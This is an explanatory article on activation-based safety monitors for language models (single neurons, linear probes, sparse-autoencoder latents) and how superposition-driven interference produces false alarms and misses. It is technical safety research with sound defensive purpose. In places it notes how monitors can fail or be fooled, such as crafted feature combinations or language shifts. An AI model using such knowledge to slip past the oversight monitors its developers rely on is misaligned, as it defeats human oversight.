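# Reliability of neuron-level and direction-level monitors under polysemanticity

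## What are neuron-level and direction-level monitors, and what is polysemanticity?

A neuron-level or direction-level monitor reads a language model's internal numbers while the model runs, computes a score from them, and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A developer might use one to catch requests for help with a cyberattack, or signs that a model is acting against its instructions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a monitor of this kind that screens all traffic and escalates anything cyber-related to a second model. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists such monitors as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring.

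The main weakness of these monitors is polysemanticity, meaning that the same internal unit often responds to several unrelated things. If a unit responds to both bomb-making and baking, a monitor that watches it for bomb-making will sometimes flag harmless text about baking.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector for it, called the *activation*, which often contains several thousand numbers. One can picture the activation as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

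A *direction* is a vector in the same space as the activation. Reading a direction means taking its inner product with the activation, which is done by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. For an activation of (3, 1) and a direction of (0.6, 0.8), that gives 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. The further the activation extends along the direction, the larger the number.

A *neuron* is a single entry of the activation at a layer that has what *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a privileged basis. In such a layer, an activation function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, acts on each entry separately, and this encourages the network to line up meaningful quantities with single entries. The residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, has no privileged basis. One could scramble its entries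 with an invertible matrix, undo the scrambling in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically. There is therefore little reason to put a threshold on entry 512 of the residual stream, though some direction in the residual stream may be very informative. Reading a neuron is the special case of reading a direction that has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else.

Monitors read certain directions because networks seem to store information along them. A *feature* is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as the text being in French or mentioning a dog, whether or not anyone has found it. The linear representation hypothesis holds that each feature has its own direction, and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by the feature's strength. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings,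 the vectors that represent single words, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues want a definition under which "cat" and "car" are features but "cat plus car" is a mixture. They lean towards "a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron", which they admit is slightly circular. This vagueness matters for monitors because whether a response counts as unrelated to the target depends on what one includes in the target.

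### Three kinds of monitor

The simplest monitor uses a single neuron that responds to the target. It takes the neuron's value at each token as the score and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a chosen threshold. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers in 2015 and 2016 inspected recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, line length and negation.

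A *linear probe* uses the whole activation. The developer collects texts that have the property and texts that lack it, runs the model on all of them, saves the activations, and fits a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart. The result is a direction w and a constant b, and the score of an activation h is

score = w · h + b.

Probes began as a research tool. According to Barez and colleagues, the method flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers used it to test whether sentence length or syntactic categories could be extracted from a given layer. A successful probe did not establish whether the network used that information. This matters less for monitoring, because an alarm can be useful as long as the probe's score tracks the property.

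The third kind of monitor starts from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each unit of the SAE is a *latent*, also called a dictionary feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, give the score of latent i as

scoreᵢ = ReLU(wᵢ · h + bᵢ).

The SAE then rebuilds the original activation by multiplying each latent's score by that latent's output direction and adding up the results. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt activation and the total size of the scores. The penalty on size pushes most scores to zero on any given token. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On an average token, fewer than 300 latents were active. One latent in the largest dictionary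 responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, so a threshold on its score can be used to detect those mentions.

Training an SAE takes no labels, but someone still has to read the texts that activate a latent and decide what it stands for. The dictionaries are also incomplete. The rebuilt activations accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, so the latents may miss a good deal of information. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. A monitor can also combine several latents, usually by fitting a small classifier to their scores, which amounts to a probe on latents instead of raw activations.

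The scores for neurons, probes and latents have nearly the same formula. Each is an inner product with a direction, sometimes with a constant added and negative values set to zero. The directions come from different sources. The architecture sets a neuron's direction, training on labelled examples produces a probe's, and training to reconstruct unlabelled activations produces a latent's. Because all three scores are inner products, overlapping directions can cause problems for any of them.

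These monitors produce one score per token, but an operator usually wants one decision per conversation. The monitor can combine the scores by taking the highest, the mean, or a running average. In tests reported on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic used a probe with an exponential moving average, which gives older tokens progressively less weight. This probe was the best first stage of a two-stage monitor when the extra computation had to stay below 5% of what the largest model required.

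The main attraction of these monitors is that they need little compute. A second language model acting as a monitor has to process the whole conversation itself, whereas a probe reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. The only extra computation is running the probe, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) points out. With 5,000 entries per activation, that means 5,000 multiplications per token, against billions for a large model. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that probes used six orders of magnitude less compute than medium-sized language models that performed about as well at the same detection task. Monitoring a single latent takes no more compute than a probe, because one can evaluate the formula above for that latent and ignore the rest. Computing all 34 million latents would take 170 billion multiplications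 per token at the same activation size.

### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron, direction or latent is *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated concepts. Elhage and colleagues found that some neurons in the models they studied map cleanly to one feature, but that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

One possible reason a neuron is polysemantic is that the feature directions are rotated relative to the neurons, which is harmless because the layer loses no information. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores "dog" along the first and "French" along the second. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, "dog" becomes (0.71, 0.71) and "French" becomes (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now rises to 0.71 for either feature, so a threshold on it can't distinguish them. But the two directions are still perpendicular, so a monitor can separate the features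 by reading the direction (0.71, 0.71), where it scores 1 for "dog" and 0 for "French". Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a rotation of this kind to show that polysemantic neurons depend on the choice of coordinates.

*Superposition*, by contrast, means that a network stores more features than it has dimensions. If a third feature is added to the two-neuron layer, no direction is left that is perpendicular to both of the others, so the third must overlap with at least one of them. Rotating the coordinates doesn't remove the overlap, because rotation leaves the angles between directions unchanged. Shi and colleagues also require that some decoder be able to recover the features to within a stated tolerance, which excludes sets of directions that overlap too much for any decoder to do so.

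Superposition implies polysemantic neurons, at least if any nonzero response counts. Each feature has to affect at least one neuron, so when there are more features than neurons, some neuron must respond to more than one. Polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, though, as the rotated layer shows. So a polysemantic neuron is weak evidence about whether a good direction for the same concept exists.

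When directions overlap, a monitor's score contains its target's contribution plus small contributions from other features present. These small contributions are called *interference*, and the size of each depends on the angle between the direction the monitor reads and the other feature's direction.

High-dimensional spaces keep these contributions small. A space of n dimensions has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Superposition is also workable because features are sparse, meaning that most of them are absent from most inputs. A passage about tax law involves neither dogs nor the Golden Gate Bridge, so those features cause no interference.

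Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case, in which two features share a single dimension and point in opposite directions, so the stored number is h = f₁ − f₂. Each feature is independently present (1) with probability p and absent (0) otherwise. A monitor for the first feature raises an alarm when h exceeds 0.5. It is correct when only the first feature is present (h = 1), when only the second is present (h = −1), and when neither is (h = 0). When both are present, they cancel, so h is 0 and the monitor misses the first feature. The monitor therefore never raises a false alarm, but it misses a fraction p of the cases where the first feature is present, which is 1% when p = 0.01 and 30% when p = 0.3. The miss rate would be higher if the features tended to occur together.

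The alarm in this example depends largely on its cut-off. Shi and colleagues show that a decoder with a ReLU recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, about 99% when p is 1%. The best purely linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are, because it cannot discard the negative values that the other feature produces. A threshold discards them just as a ReLU does, so a direction can support a decent alarm even if it measures a feature's strength poorly.

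The idea that networks share dimensions in this way is older than its current name. Barez and colleagues point to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986 on concepts spread across many units. Elhage and colleagues credit earlier interpretability papers with speculating about superposition, and they relate it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long, mostly zero vector from a few measurements. They demonstrated superposition by training small networks to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important, gave them perpendicular directions, and dropped the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

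This is the origin of the modern *superposition hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, so many neurons in real networks are polysemantic because those networks do the same thing on a much larger scale. Elhage and colleagues cautioned that it was "very unclear" what would carry over from toy models to real networks.

### Counting a monitor's errors

A monitor can raise an alarm on a harmless case (a *false alarm*) or fail to raise one on a target case (a *miss*). Suppose an operator runs a monitor on 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are target cases.

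| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target cases | 90 | 10 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless cases | 99 (false alarms) | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

*Recall* is the share of target cases that the monitor catches, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless cases that trigger an alarm, here 99 out of 9,900, or 1%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that are correct, here 90 out of 189, or about 48%. Precision depends on how rare the target is. With only 10 target cases among the 10,000, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so precision would be about 8%.

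Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so researchers often report a number that doesn't depend on the threshold. The *AUROC* is the chance that a random target case scores above a random harmless one. If three target cases score 5, 3 and 2 and two harmless cases score 4 and 1, the target case scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Because the AUROC doesn't reflect the chosen threshold or how rare the target is, a monitor with an excellent AUROC can still produce an overwhelming number of false alarms.

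None of these numbers shows why a monitor made an error. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes*, a post about the high-stakes probes mentioned above, reports that a sentence about taking a food delivery through the emergency exit scored as high-stakes. Overlap could explain this error, if the direction for emergency exits lies close to the one that the probe reads. The word "emergency" might also have appeared mostly in the high-stakes training examples, so that the probe learned to detect the word instead of the danger. The threshold might be too low. Or the cause might be *distribution shift*, a difference between the inputs a monitor was trained on and the inputs it receives in use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* found a clear case of distribution shift in probes that were trained on short inputs and failed on long ones.

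It matters how many of a monitor's errors come from overlap between features, because other errors have different remedies. Better examples can correct a probe that has learned the wrong word, and training on long inputs can reduce errors on long inputs. Overlap still limits the monitor after such repairs, because once the directions of the other features span the space, no direction is perpendicular to all of them. Even a probe with flawless labels will then pick up some interference.

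## How does overlap between directions produce false alarms and misses?

Interference can push a harmless text's score above the threshold or pull a target's score below it. How often this happens depends on how many other features are present and how much their directions overlap with the monitored direction.

### The interference formula

Suppose a layer has n dimensions and the model stores m features in it. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation is

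h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zⱼ is the strength of feature j on the current token and aⱼ is the direction that stores it. On any one token, k of the strengths are nonzero. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, call aⱼ the *representation vector* of feature j. They call the vector that reads feature i its *probe vector*, bᵢ. (This is the w in the formula for a linear probe, and has nothing to do with the constant b there.)

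Taking the inner product of bᵢ with the activation gives one term for each feature:

scoreᵢ = zᵢ(bᵢ · aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ · aⱼ), where the sum runs over every feature j other than i.

If we scale the probe vector bᵢ so that bᵢ · aᵢ = 1, the target feature contributes exactly its own strength to the score. Every other feature contributes interference equal to its strength times its overlap with bᵢ. Garg and colleagues call a contribution positive interference when it raises the score and negative interference when it lowers it.

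Here is a monitor with a threshold of 0.5, on texts where every feature present has strength 1.

| Features present | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 1.0 | correct alarm |
| One harmless feature with overlap 0.3 | 0.3 | correctly no alarm |
| Two harmless features with overlap 0.3 each | 0.6 | false alarm |
| Target and a harmless feature with overlap −0.6 | 0.4 | miss |

Neither of the harmless features with overlap 0.3 causes an alarm alone, so a developer who tested the monitor on one subject at a time wouldn't find the false alarm. Moving the threshold can't fix both errors. The harmless text with two features scores 0.6 and the missed target text scores 0.4, so any threshold low enough to catch the target text also flags the harmless text.

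A feature's strength affects the score as much as its overlap does. A single harmless feature with overlap 0.3 also produces a score of 0.6 if its strength is 2. Interference can also make a monitor detect a target by luck. A weak target with strength 0.4 scores 0.7 when it appears with a feature of overlap 0.3 and strength 1, but the monitor can miss the same target when it appears with other features.

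### Cancelling overlaps with a better probe vector

Reading a feature along its own representation vector, so that bᵢ = aᵢ, isn't always the best choice, as Garg and colleagues show with the features "cat" and "happy". To put numbers on their example, let the representation vector of "cat" be (1, 0) and that of "happy" be (0.6, 0.8). These unit vectors have a dot product of 0.6, so a monitor that reads along (1, 0) gives a happy text without cats a "cat" score of 0.6, which is a false alarm.

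If the probe vector for "cat" is instead (1, −0.75), it gives "cat" a score of 1 and "happy" a score of 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Similarly, the probe vector (0, 1.25) for "happy" gives "happy" a score of 1 and "cat" a score of 0. The two representation vectors overlap as much as before, but the formula uses only the overlap between each probe vector and the other feature's representation vector, which is zero because they are perpendicular.

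The new probe vector for "cat" has length 1.25, so the correction also magnifies any noise in the activation by 25%. If the two features overlapped by 0.99, the probe vector would need a length of about 7 and would magnify noise about sevenfold.

The correction can also create a new overlap. Suppose the model stores a third feature, "legal", along (0, 1). This is perpendicular to "cat", so the original monitor scores it 0. The corrected monitor scores it −0.75, so a text about cats and the law scores only 0.25 and the monitor misses the cat. In two dimensions, no probe vector for "cat" can cancel both "happy" and "legal". In n dimensions, a probe vector has n adjustable numbers. Fixing the response to the target uses up one degree of freedom, and the remaining n − 1 can cancel the overlaps with n − 1 other features. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features, more than 99% of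 the features would be left uncancelled.

Shi and colleagues calculate how much the best probe vectors reduce error on average, assuming that all features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that their directions are spread as evenly as possible. Replacing bᵢ = aᵢ with the best linear readout divides the total squared error by m/n, the ratio of features to dimensions. In a layer with four times as many features as dimensions, the error falls to a quarter of what it was, but it still equals three quarters of the features' variance. These figures apply to measuring a feature's strength, not to detecting its presence.

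The distinction between probe vectors and representation vectors also affects how to read published tables of feature similarity, because every probe can work even when all the representation vectors point in almost the same direction. Garg and colleagues construct such a case. They start with almost perpendicular vectors, then add a large multiple of one common vector to every representation vector and a large multiple of a different common vector to every probe vector. The two common vectors are almost perpendicular to each other and to all the original vectors, so the additions hardly change any inner product between a probe vector and a representation vector. This construction requires long vectors. If all the vectors have length close to 1 and the readings are accurate, a feature's probe vector and representation vector must nearly coincide, and the vectors of different features must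 be nearly perpendicular.

A high cosine between two features' directions doesn't establish that their monitors interfere. In a sparse autoencoder, interference depends on the inner product of one latent's reading direction with another latent's output direction. Garg and colleagues suggest that confusion about whether the reading or output direction is the "true" one comes from overlooking that a feature can have both.

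### How many features can linear probes read at once?

No probe vector can cancel every overlap, so the remaining overlaps have to be small. Garg and colleagues work out how many dimensions this takes. They require each of the m features to have a probe whose reading is within ε of the feature's true strength, for every combination of up to k active features with strengths between −1 and 1.

If the number of dimensions n is on the order of k² log m / ε², k active features can't shift any score by more than ε. To show this, Garg and colleagues fill the representation vectors with random entries of 1/√n and −1/√n and use the same vectors as probes. Every pair of vectors then overlaps by less than ε/k, so the combined effect of k active features stays within ε.

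They also prove that any scheme needs at least on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) dimensions. In both formulas, the total number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k, the number of features a layer can hold grows exponentially with its dimensions. Doubling k, the number of features active at the same time, roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

The proof of this lower bound starts from a table with a row for each probe and a column for each feature, where the entry in row i and column j is bᵢ · aⱼ. Accurate readings require entries close to 1 on the diagonal and close to 0 elsewhere, so the table must be close to an identity matrix. An identity matrix of size m has rank m because its rows are all independent. But every row of this table comes from a probe vector with n entries, so its rank can't exceed n. A theorem that Noga Alon published in 2003 limits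 how closely a low-rank matrix can approximate the identity, so if n is too small, some entry off the diagonal must exceed ε/k.

One such overlap isn't enough for a contradiction, because an error of ε requires k of them on the same probe. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every subset of about m/4k features and find that each subset contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for at least one probe to overlap by more than ε/k with 2k different features. At least k of those overlaps have the same sign, so a text that contains those k features shifts the probe's score by more than ε.

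Garg and colleagues show that an alarm needs no fewer dimensions than an accurate measurement, even though it only has to decide whether the target is present. Suppose features are simply present or absent, and each probe has its own threshold and is scaled so that its target alone scores 1. The threshold must then lie between 0, the score of an empty text, and 1. If the layer has too few dimensions, some probe has k harmless features that each shift its score by more than 1/k, either all upward or all downward. If they shift it upward, all k together push the score above 1 without the target, which causes a false alarm. If they shift it downward, k − 1 of them push the score below 1/k even when the target is present, which causes a miss if the threshold is 1/k or higher.

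Adding a bias doesn't help, because it shifts every score by the same amount, which is equivalent to moving the threshold. An activation function such as ReLU doesn't help either, because it never reverses the order of two scores. A harmless text that scores higher than a target text can't fall below it afterwards. The bound therefore applies to a latent in a standard sparse autoencoder as well as to a linear probe.

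A non-linear decoder can reduce false alarms and misses by searching for the sparsest combination of features that adds up to the observed activation. If "happy" is part of that combination, the decoder attributes the overlap to "happy" instead of counting it as evidence for "cat". Results from compressed sensing show that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough to recover exactly every combination of k active features out of m, if there is no noise and the directions are suitable. The decoder needs every feature's direction, however, and usually takes many steps per token.

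*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that recovering a million features, with 100 active at once, takes about 920 dimensions with a non-linear decoder and about 20,000 with a linear one. The paper notes that a typical model has 4,096, enough for non-linear recovery but far too few for linear recovery. But both estimates come from setting unknown constants in the formulas to 1. Garg and colleagues use a construction with known constants, which needs about 2.2 million dimensions for an error below 0.5. So linear decoding does need more dimensions than non-linear, but the theory doesn't establish whether 4,096 dimensions are enough for linear decoding.

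The lower bound rules out having an error-free linear probe for every feature simultaneously, but any particular probe could still be error-free. For example, a model could represent "bomb-making" in its own dimension and all other features in the remaining n − 1, and a probe for bomb-making would then have no interference. An operator who needs ten probes may find that all ten are error-free, but the operator doesn't choose which features the model stores cleanly.

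Some combinations of features can't be identified from the activation, no matter how much computation a decoder uses. Shi and colleagues place three features in two dimensions at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair overlaps by −0.5. If one feature is present, its own monitor scores 1, the other two score −0.5, and all three are correct. If all three are present with equal strength, their directions add up to zero, and the activation is identical to that of a text with none of them.

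### What happens with typical combinations

The worst case requires a text that combines many features whose overlaps with one probe all have the same sign. In most texts, positive and negative contributions partly cancel. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, calculates how many dimensions are enough in that situation. Vompa fixes a set of k active features, draws all m directions at random, and reads each feature along its own direction. If no strength exceeds 1, all m readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ as long as

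n ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ).

Two random directions in n dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√n. If k such overlaps all have the same sign, they add up to k/√n, and keeping this total below a limit ε takes k²/ε² dimensions. If their signs are random, the total is typically only √k/√n, so k/ε² dimensions are enough, and the number needed grows in proportion to k instead of k².

The difference is large in practice. With 4,096 dimensions, a million features, a permitted error of 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, Vompa's formula allows 26 active features. The random construction of Garg and colleagues allows only 3, because it has to work for all combinations.

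| Guarantee | Dimensions | Combinations covered | Directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear readout, Garg and colleagues | order k², up to logarithms (sufficient and necessary) | every combination of up to k features | the best possible choice |
| Linear readout, Vompa | order k log m (sufficient) | one combination, fixed in advance | random |
| Non-linear decoding (compressed sensing) | order k log(m/k) (sufficient) | every combination of up to k features, without noise | any suitable set, such as random ones |

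The two linear results are consistent. The probability in Vompa's theorem is over the draw of the directions, so a given set of directions may still fail on some combinations of features. If texts combine features without regard to the directions, the theorem implies that the share of combinations with a bad reading is on average at most δ.

One can estimate a single monitor's error rate directly. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and random feature directions, every active feature has strength 1, and the monitor's threshold is 0.5. Each active feature contributes interference with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or 1/64. The total interference from k active features is approximately normal, with a standard deviation of √k/64. For 64 active features, the standard deviation is 0.125, so interference must reach four standard deviations to cause a false alarm.

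| Active features | Standard deviation of interference | False alarms per reading | Chance of at least one in 1,000 independent readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.088 | 8 in a billion | 0.0008% |
| 64 | 0.125 | 3 in 100,000 | 3% |
| 128 | 0.177 | 0.23% | 90% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 2.3% | almost certain |

Increasing the number of active features from 64 to 128 multiplies the error rate by more than 70. In simulations with 64 to 512 dimensions and 40,000 trials per setting, Vompa found that an estimate based on the normal distribution came close to the measured failure rate when failures were rare.

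It is hard to say which row describes a real model. Latents may not match the model's features, and they differ in strength, so the average of just under 300 active latents per token in Claude 3 Sonnet may not mean that the last row applies. The variance of the interference is the sum of the squared strengths divided by n, so 256 features at half strength cause as much interference as 64 at full strength. A single feature with strength 16 causes as much as 256 features with strength 1. Vompa compared a language model, Qwen3-4B, with an image model and found that the language model's strengths fell off much more steeply, with a few extreme values. If that is typical, most of a monitor's interference may come from a few very strong features.

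Activations also contain a residual that isn't a sum of features, and its variance adds to that of the interference. If interference already takes up most of a monitor's margin, the monitor can't tolerate much of this added noise. For example, if 64 features are active and the residual has a standard deviation of 0.1, the total standard deviation rises only from 0.125 to 0.16, but false alarms become almost 30 times as common, at about 9 in 10,000.

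A monitor is about as likely to miss a target that is present as to raise a false alarm for one that is absent, since a present target still receives interference from the other k − 1 active features. But most readings are of absent features. If an operator runs 1,000 monitors on a text that contains five of their targets, 995 readings could produce a false alarm and five could produce a miss.

Even in this favourable setting, some combinations of features reliably cause false alarms. Among a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the eight that overlap most with a given probe overlap by about 0.07 each. A text with all eight features would score about 0.56 without the target, just above the threshold of 0.5. A text with the 64 that overlap most would score about 4, whereas 64 typical features cause a false alarm only 3 times in 100,000. Such a text is unlikely to occur by accident,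 but an attacker could search for one.

### Why the errors recur

The table treats every reading as a new draw of the directions. In a trained model, the directions are fixed, so the same features at the same strengths always produce the same interference. "3 in 100,000" is therefore the share of combinations of features and strengths that cause a false alarm, and the monitor is either always right or always wrong about a given combination.

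Suppose a conversation of 1,000 tokens covers ten subjects for 100 tokens each, and the active features stay the same within each subject. The monitor then has ten independent chances of a false alarm instead of 1,000, so the probability of at least one falls from 3% to 0.03%. But each false alarm now repeats on 100 tokens in a row, so the expected number of false alarms, counted per token, is unchanged. Averaging the score over those tokens would remove most of an error that was independent on each token, but it doesn't reduce this one, which is the same on all of them. A user whose work involves an unlucky combination of subjects will keep setting off the alarm, while most other users never will.

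Some evidence from real language models suggests that errors follow the geometry in this way. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the angles between concepts predict which combinations a model gets wrong. One task used two-step questions, such as the birth year of the author of *1984*. They kept only questions whose steps the model could answer separately. They recorded the activations for the separate steps, subtracted the average activation for that type of prompt, and measured how much the two steps overlapped.

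The model failed more often on combinations with more overlap, and Lu and colleagues could predict this without running the combined questions. When they grouped the questions for Llama-3.2-3B by overlap, the correlation between overlap and accuracy was −0.855. They found similar relationships in OLMo-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. They also found them in a second task that combined facts with languages, except for Chinese in Qwen2.5-14B.

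These errors are in the model's answers, though, not in a monitor's alarms. A correlation between group averages also tends to be stronger than the relationship for single questions, and steps with similar directions could be hard to combine for other reasons. Still, one would expect these results if interference depended on fixed pairs of concepts.

Recurring errors are a particular problem when a text combines concepts that never occurred together in the monitor's training examples. Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained linear probes on artificial data that lacked some combinations of concepts, and the probes often failed when those combinations appeared. The cat example shows how this can happen. If the training texts contain "cat" and "happy" but never "legal", the probe vector (1, −0.75) makes no errors on them, but its overlap with "legal" can cause an error on the first text about cats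 and the law.

Some of these failures may come from flawed training data rather than overlap, because a probe may have learned to detect a second concept that always accompanied the target. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text, so the size of the effect in real monitors is unknown.

The directions in a trained model aren't random either, so the error rates in the table are only a point of reference. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites relevant to AI safety, such as honesty and deception. For each pair, they generated matched stories and took the difference between the mean activations. In Qwen3-8B, the directions fell into 30 clusters that they could name by theme. A monitor for one concept therefore tends to pick up related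 concepts much more than the random model predicts.

The direction for a concept can also change with the language of the text. Scherbakov and colleagues found that the direction separating two opposites was somewhat different in Mandarin stories than in stories in the other four languages they used. These shifts were more alike across concepts than random directions would be, with an average cosine 10 to 15 times as high. A change of language could therefore disturb many monitors in a similar way.

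Training also arranges features according to which ones occur together. Shi and colleagues describe toy models from *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) in which correlated features get directions that help reconstruct one another. Features that rarely occur together can share opposite directions, like the two features in one dimension described earlier. Both arrangements work well on ordinary texts but badly on unusual ones.

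Vompa gives "Christmas" and "December" as an example of features that might have similar directions. Suppose the two directions overlap by 0.6, and a monitor for Christmas reads along the "Christmas" direction with a threshold of 0.5. A passing mention of Christmas with strength 0.4 scores 1.0 in a text about December, so the monitor catches it. The same mention in a text about July scores 0.4, so the monitor misses it. A December tax notice that doesn't mention Christmas scores 0.6 and raises a false alarm.

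## How well does a single neuron work as a detector?

Some neurons detect a concept well, but many also fire on unrelated inputs, and the usual way of labelling neurons doesn't reveal the difference.

### How a neuron gets its label

To label a neuron, a researcher runs the network on a large collection of inputs, sorts them by how strongly they activate the neuron, and looks for a common theme in the top ten or twenty, or has a language model look for one. The label therefore describes only the strongest activations.

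A neuron's label can be based only on the texts that activate it most strongly, but a monitor also responds to weaker activations. Suppose a neuron reaches values between 5 and 10 on chemistry texts and between 3 and 7 on recipes. The twenty texts with the highest values may all be about chemistry, so the neuron gets the label "chemistry". A threshold of 5 catches every chemistry text but also flags many recipes. Raising the threshold to 7 excludes the recipes but misses the chemistry texts with lower values.

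In 2015, Zhou and colleagues called a neuron in an image network an "object detector" if more than 75% of the 60 images that activated it most showed the same thing, such as a lamp. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested neurons in the image classifier AlexNet on all 721,536 images that it classified correctly, or about 720 for each of its 1,000 classes. A neuron's top 60 images therefore cover at most about 8% of a typical class. Gale and colleagues instead scored each neuron at the threshold where its recall exceeded its false-alarm rate by the most. Even the most selective neurons had low recall, a high false-alarm rate, or both.

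### Labels that fail on other texts

A neuron's label can also depend on which texts the researcher used. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran Google's language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences in one Wikipedia dataset began with dates and described historical events, and the top sentences from novels described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

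Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets were the ten that most activated a neuron and which were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in only 14% of the random ones. But the 25 neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the datasets. A higher activation threshold wouldn't always separate these patterns, because the activation strengths of the top ten sentences from one dataset overlapped with those from another in 38% of comparisons.

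These "neurons" were entries of BERT's final hidden state, which has no privileged basis, and random directions produced patterns about as often (82%). The experiment is good evidence that a convincing label can be wrong, but weaker evidence about neurons in MLP layers, which apply an activation function to each entry.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (*Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, 2023) studied MLP neurons in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained probes for each of more than 100 features and let each probe use only a few neurons; a probe limited to one neuron is a single-neuron monitor.

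Researchers looked for neurons in early layers that detect two-word phrases such as "social security" and "prime factors". They tested each neuron against negative examples that contained only one of the two words, next to some other word. Many single neurons told the two apart almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One that detected "prime factors" also fired on "International Coven", and in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 excerpts that activated it most contained German words beginning with "Schönhe". A developer who had tested this neuron only on phrases containing "prime" or "factors" alone would have expected almost no false alarms.

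Middle layers contained more promising neurons. Some fired almost only on French text, and one fired on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When Gurnee and colleagues set the smallest model's French neuron to zero, the model's prediction loss rose by 8% on French text and hardly changed elsewhere.

Even these neurons had exceptions. The French neuron also fired on French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons didn't fire on code comments. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that random samples can't rule out that a neuron also fires on something very rare. If a neuron fires on an unrelated subject that accounts for one token in a million, a test on 100,000 random tokens has a 90% chance of containing no example. An operator who processes a billion tokens a day would still get about 1,000 false alarms a day from that subject.

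Precision also depends on how common the target is, so a test with a larger share of targets than ordinary text overstates a neuron's precision. One neuron scored above 0.95 on F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as a detector of paper titles. Yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations in the raw text, and the rest were section headings.

### Testing written explanations

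In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write explanations for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. GPT-4 then used each explanation to predict the neuron's activations on ten excerpts, and the researchers scored the explanation by the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 300 neurons from the top 0.6%, those with scores of at least 0.8. They treated each neuron as a detector that fires whenever its activation is above zero. To measure misses, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put each into a sentence. To measure false alarms, they searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the text fit the explanation.

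As monitors, the neurons had a recall of 64% (the share of text fitting their explanations that they fired on) and a precision of only 50% (the share of text they fired on that fitted). Huang and colleagues swap these terms because they treat the explanation as a prediction about the neuron. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of zero, so the original explanations did contain information. But among these 300 neurons, those with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have a higher F1.

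This is because five of the ten excerpts came from the neuron's strongest activations and the other five were random. If a neuron also fires weakly on a subject that appears in one excerpt in 1,000, the five random excerpts have a 0.5% chance of including that subject. Huang and colleagues make a similar calculation for misses.

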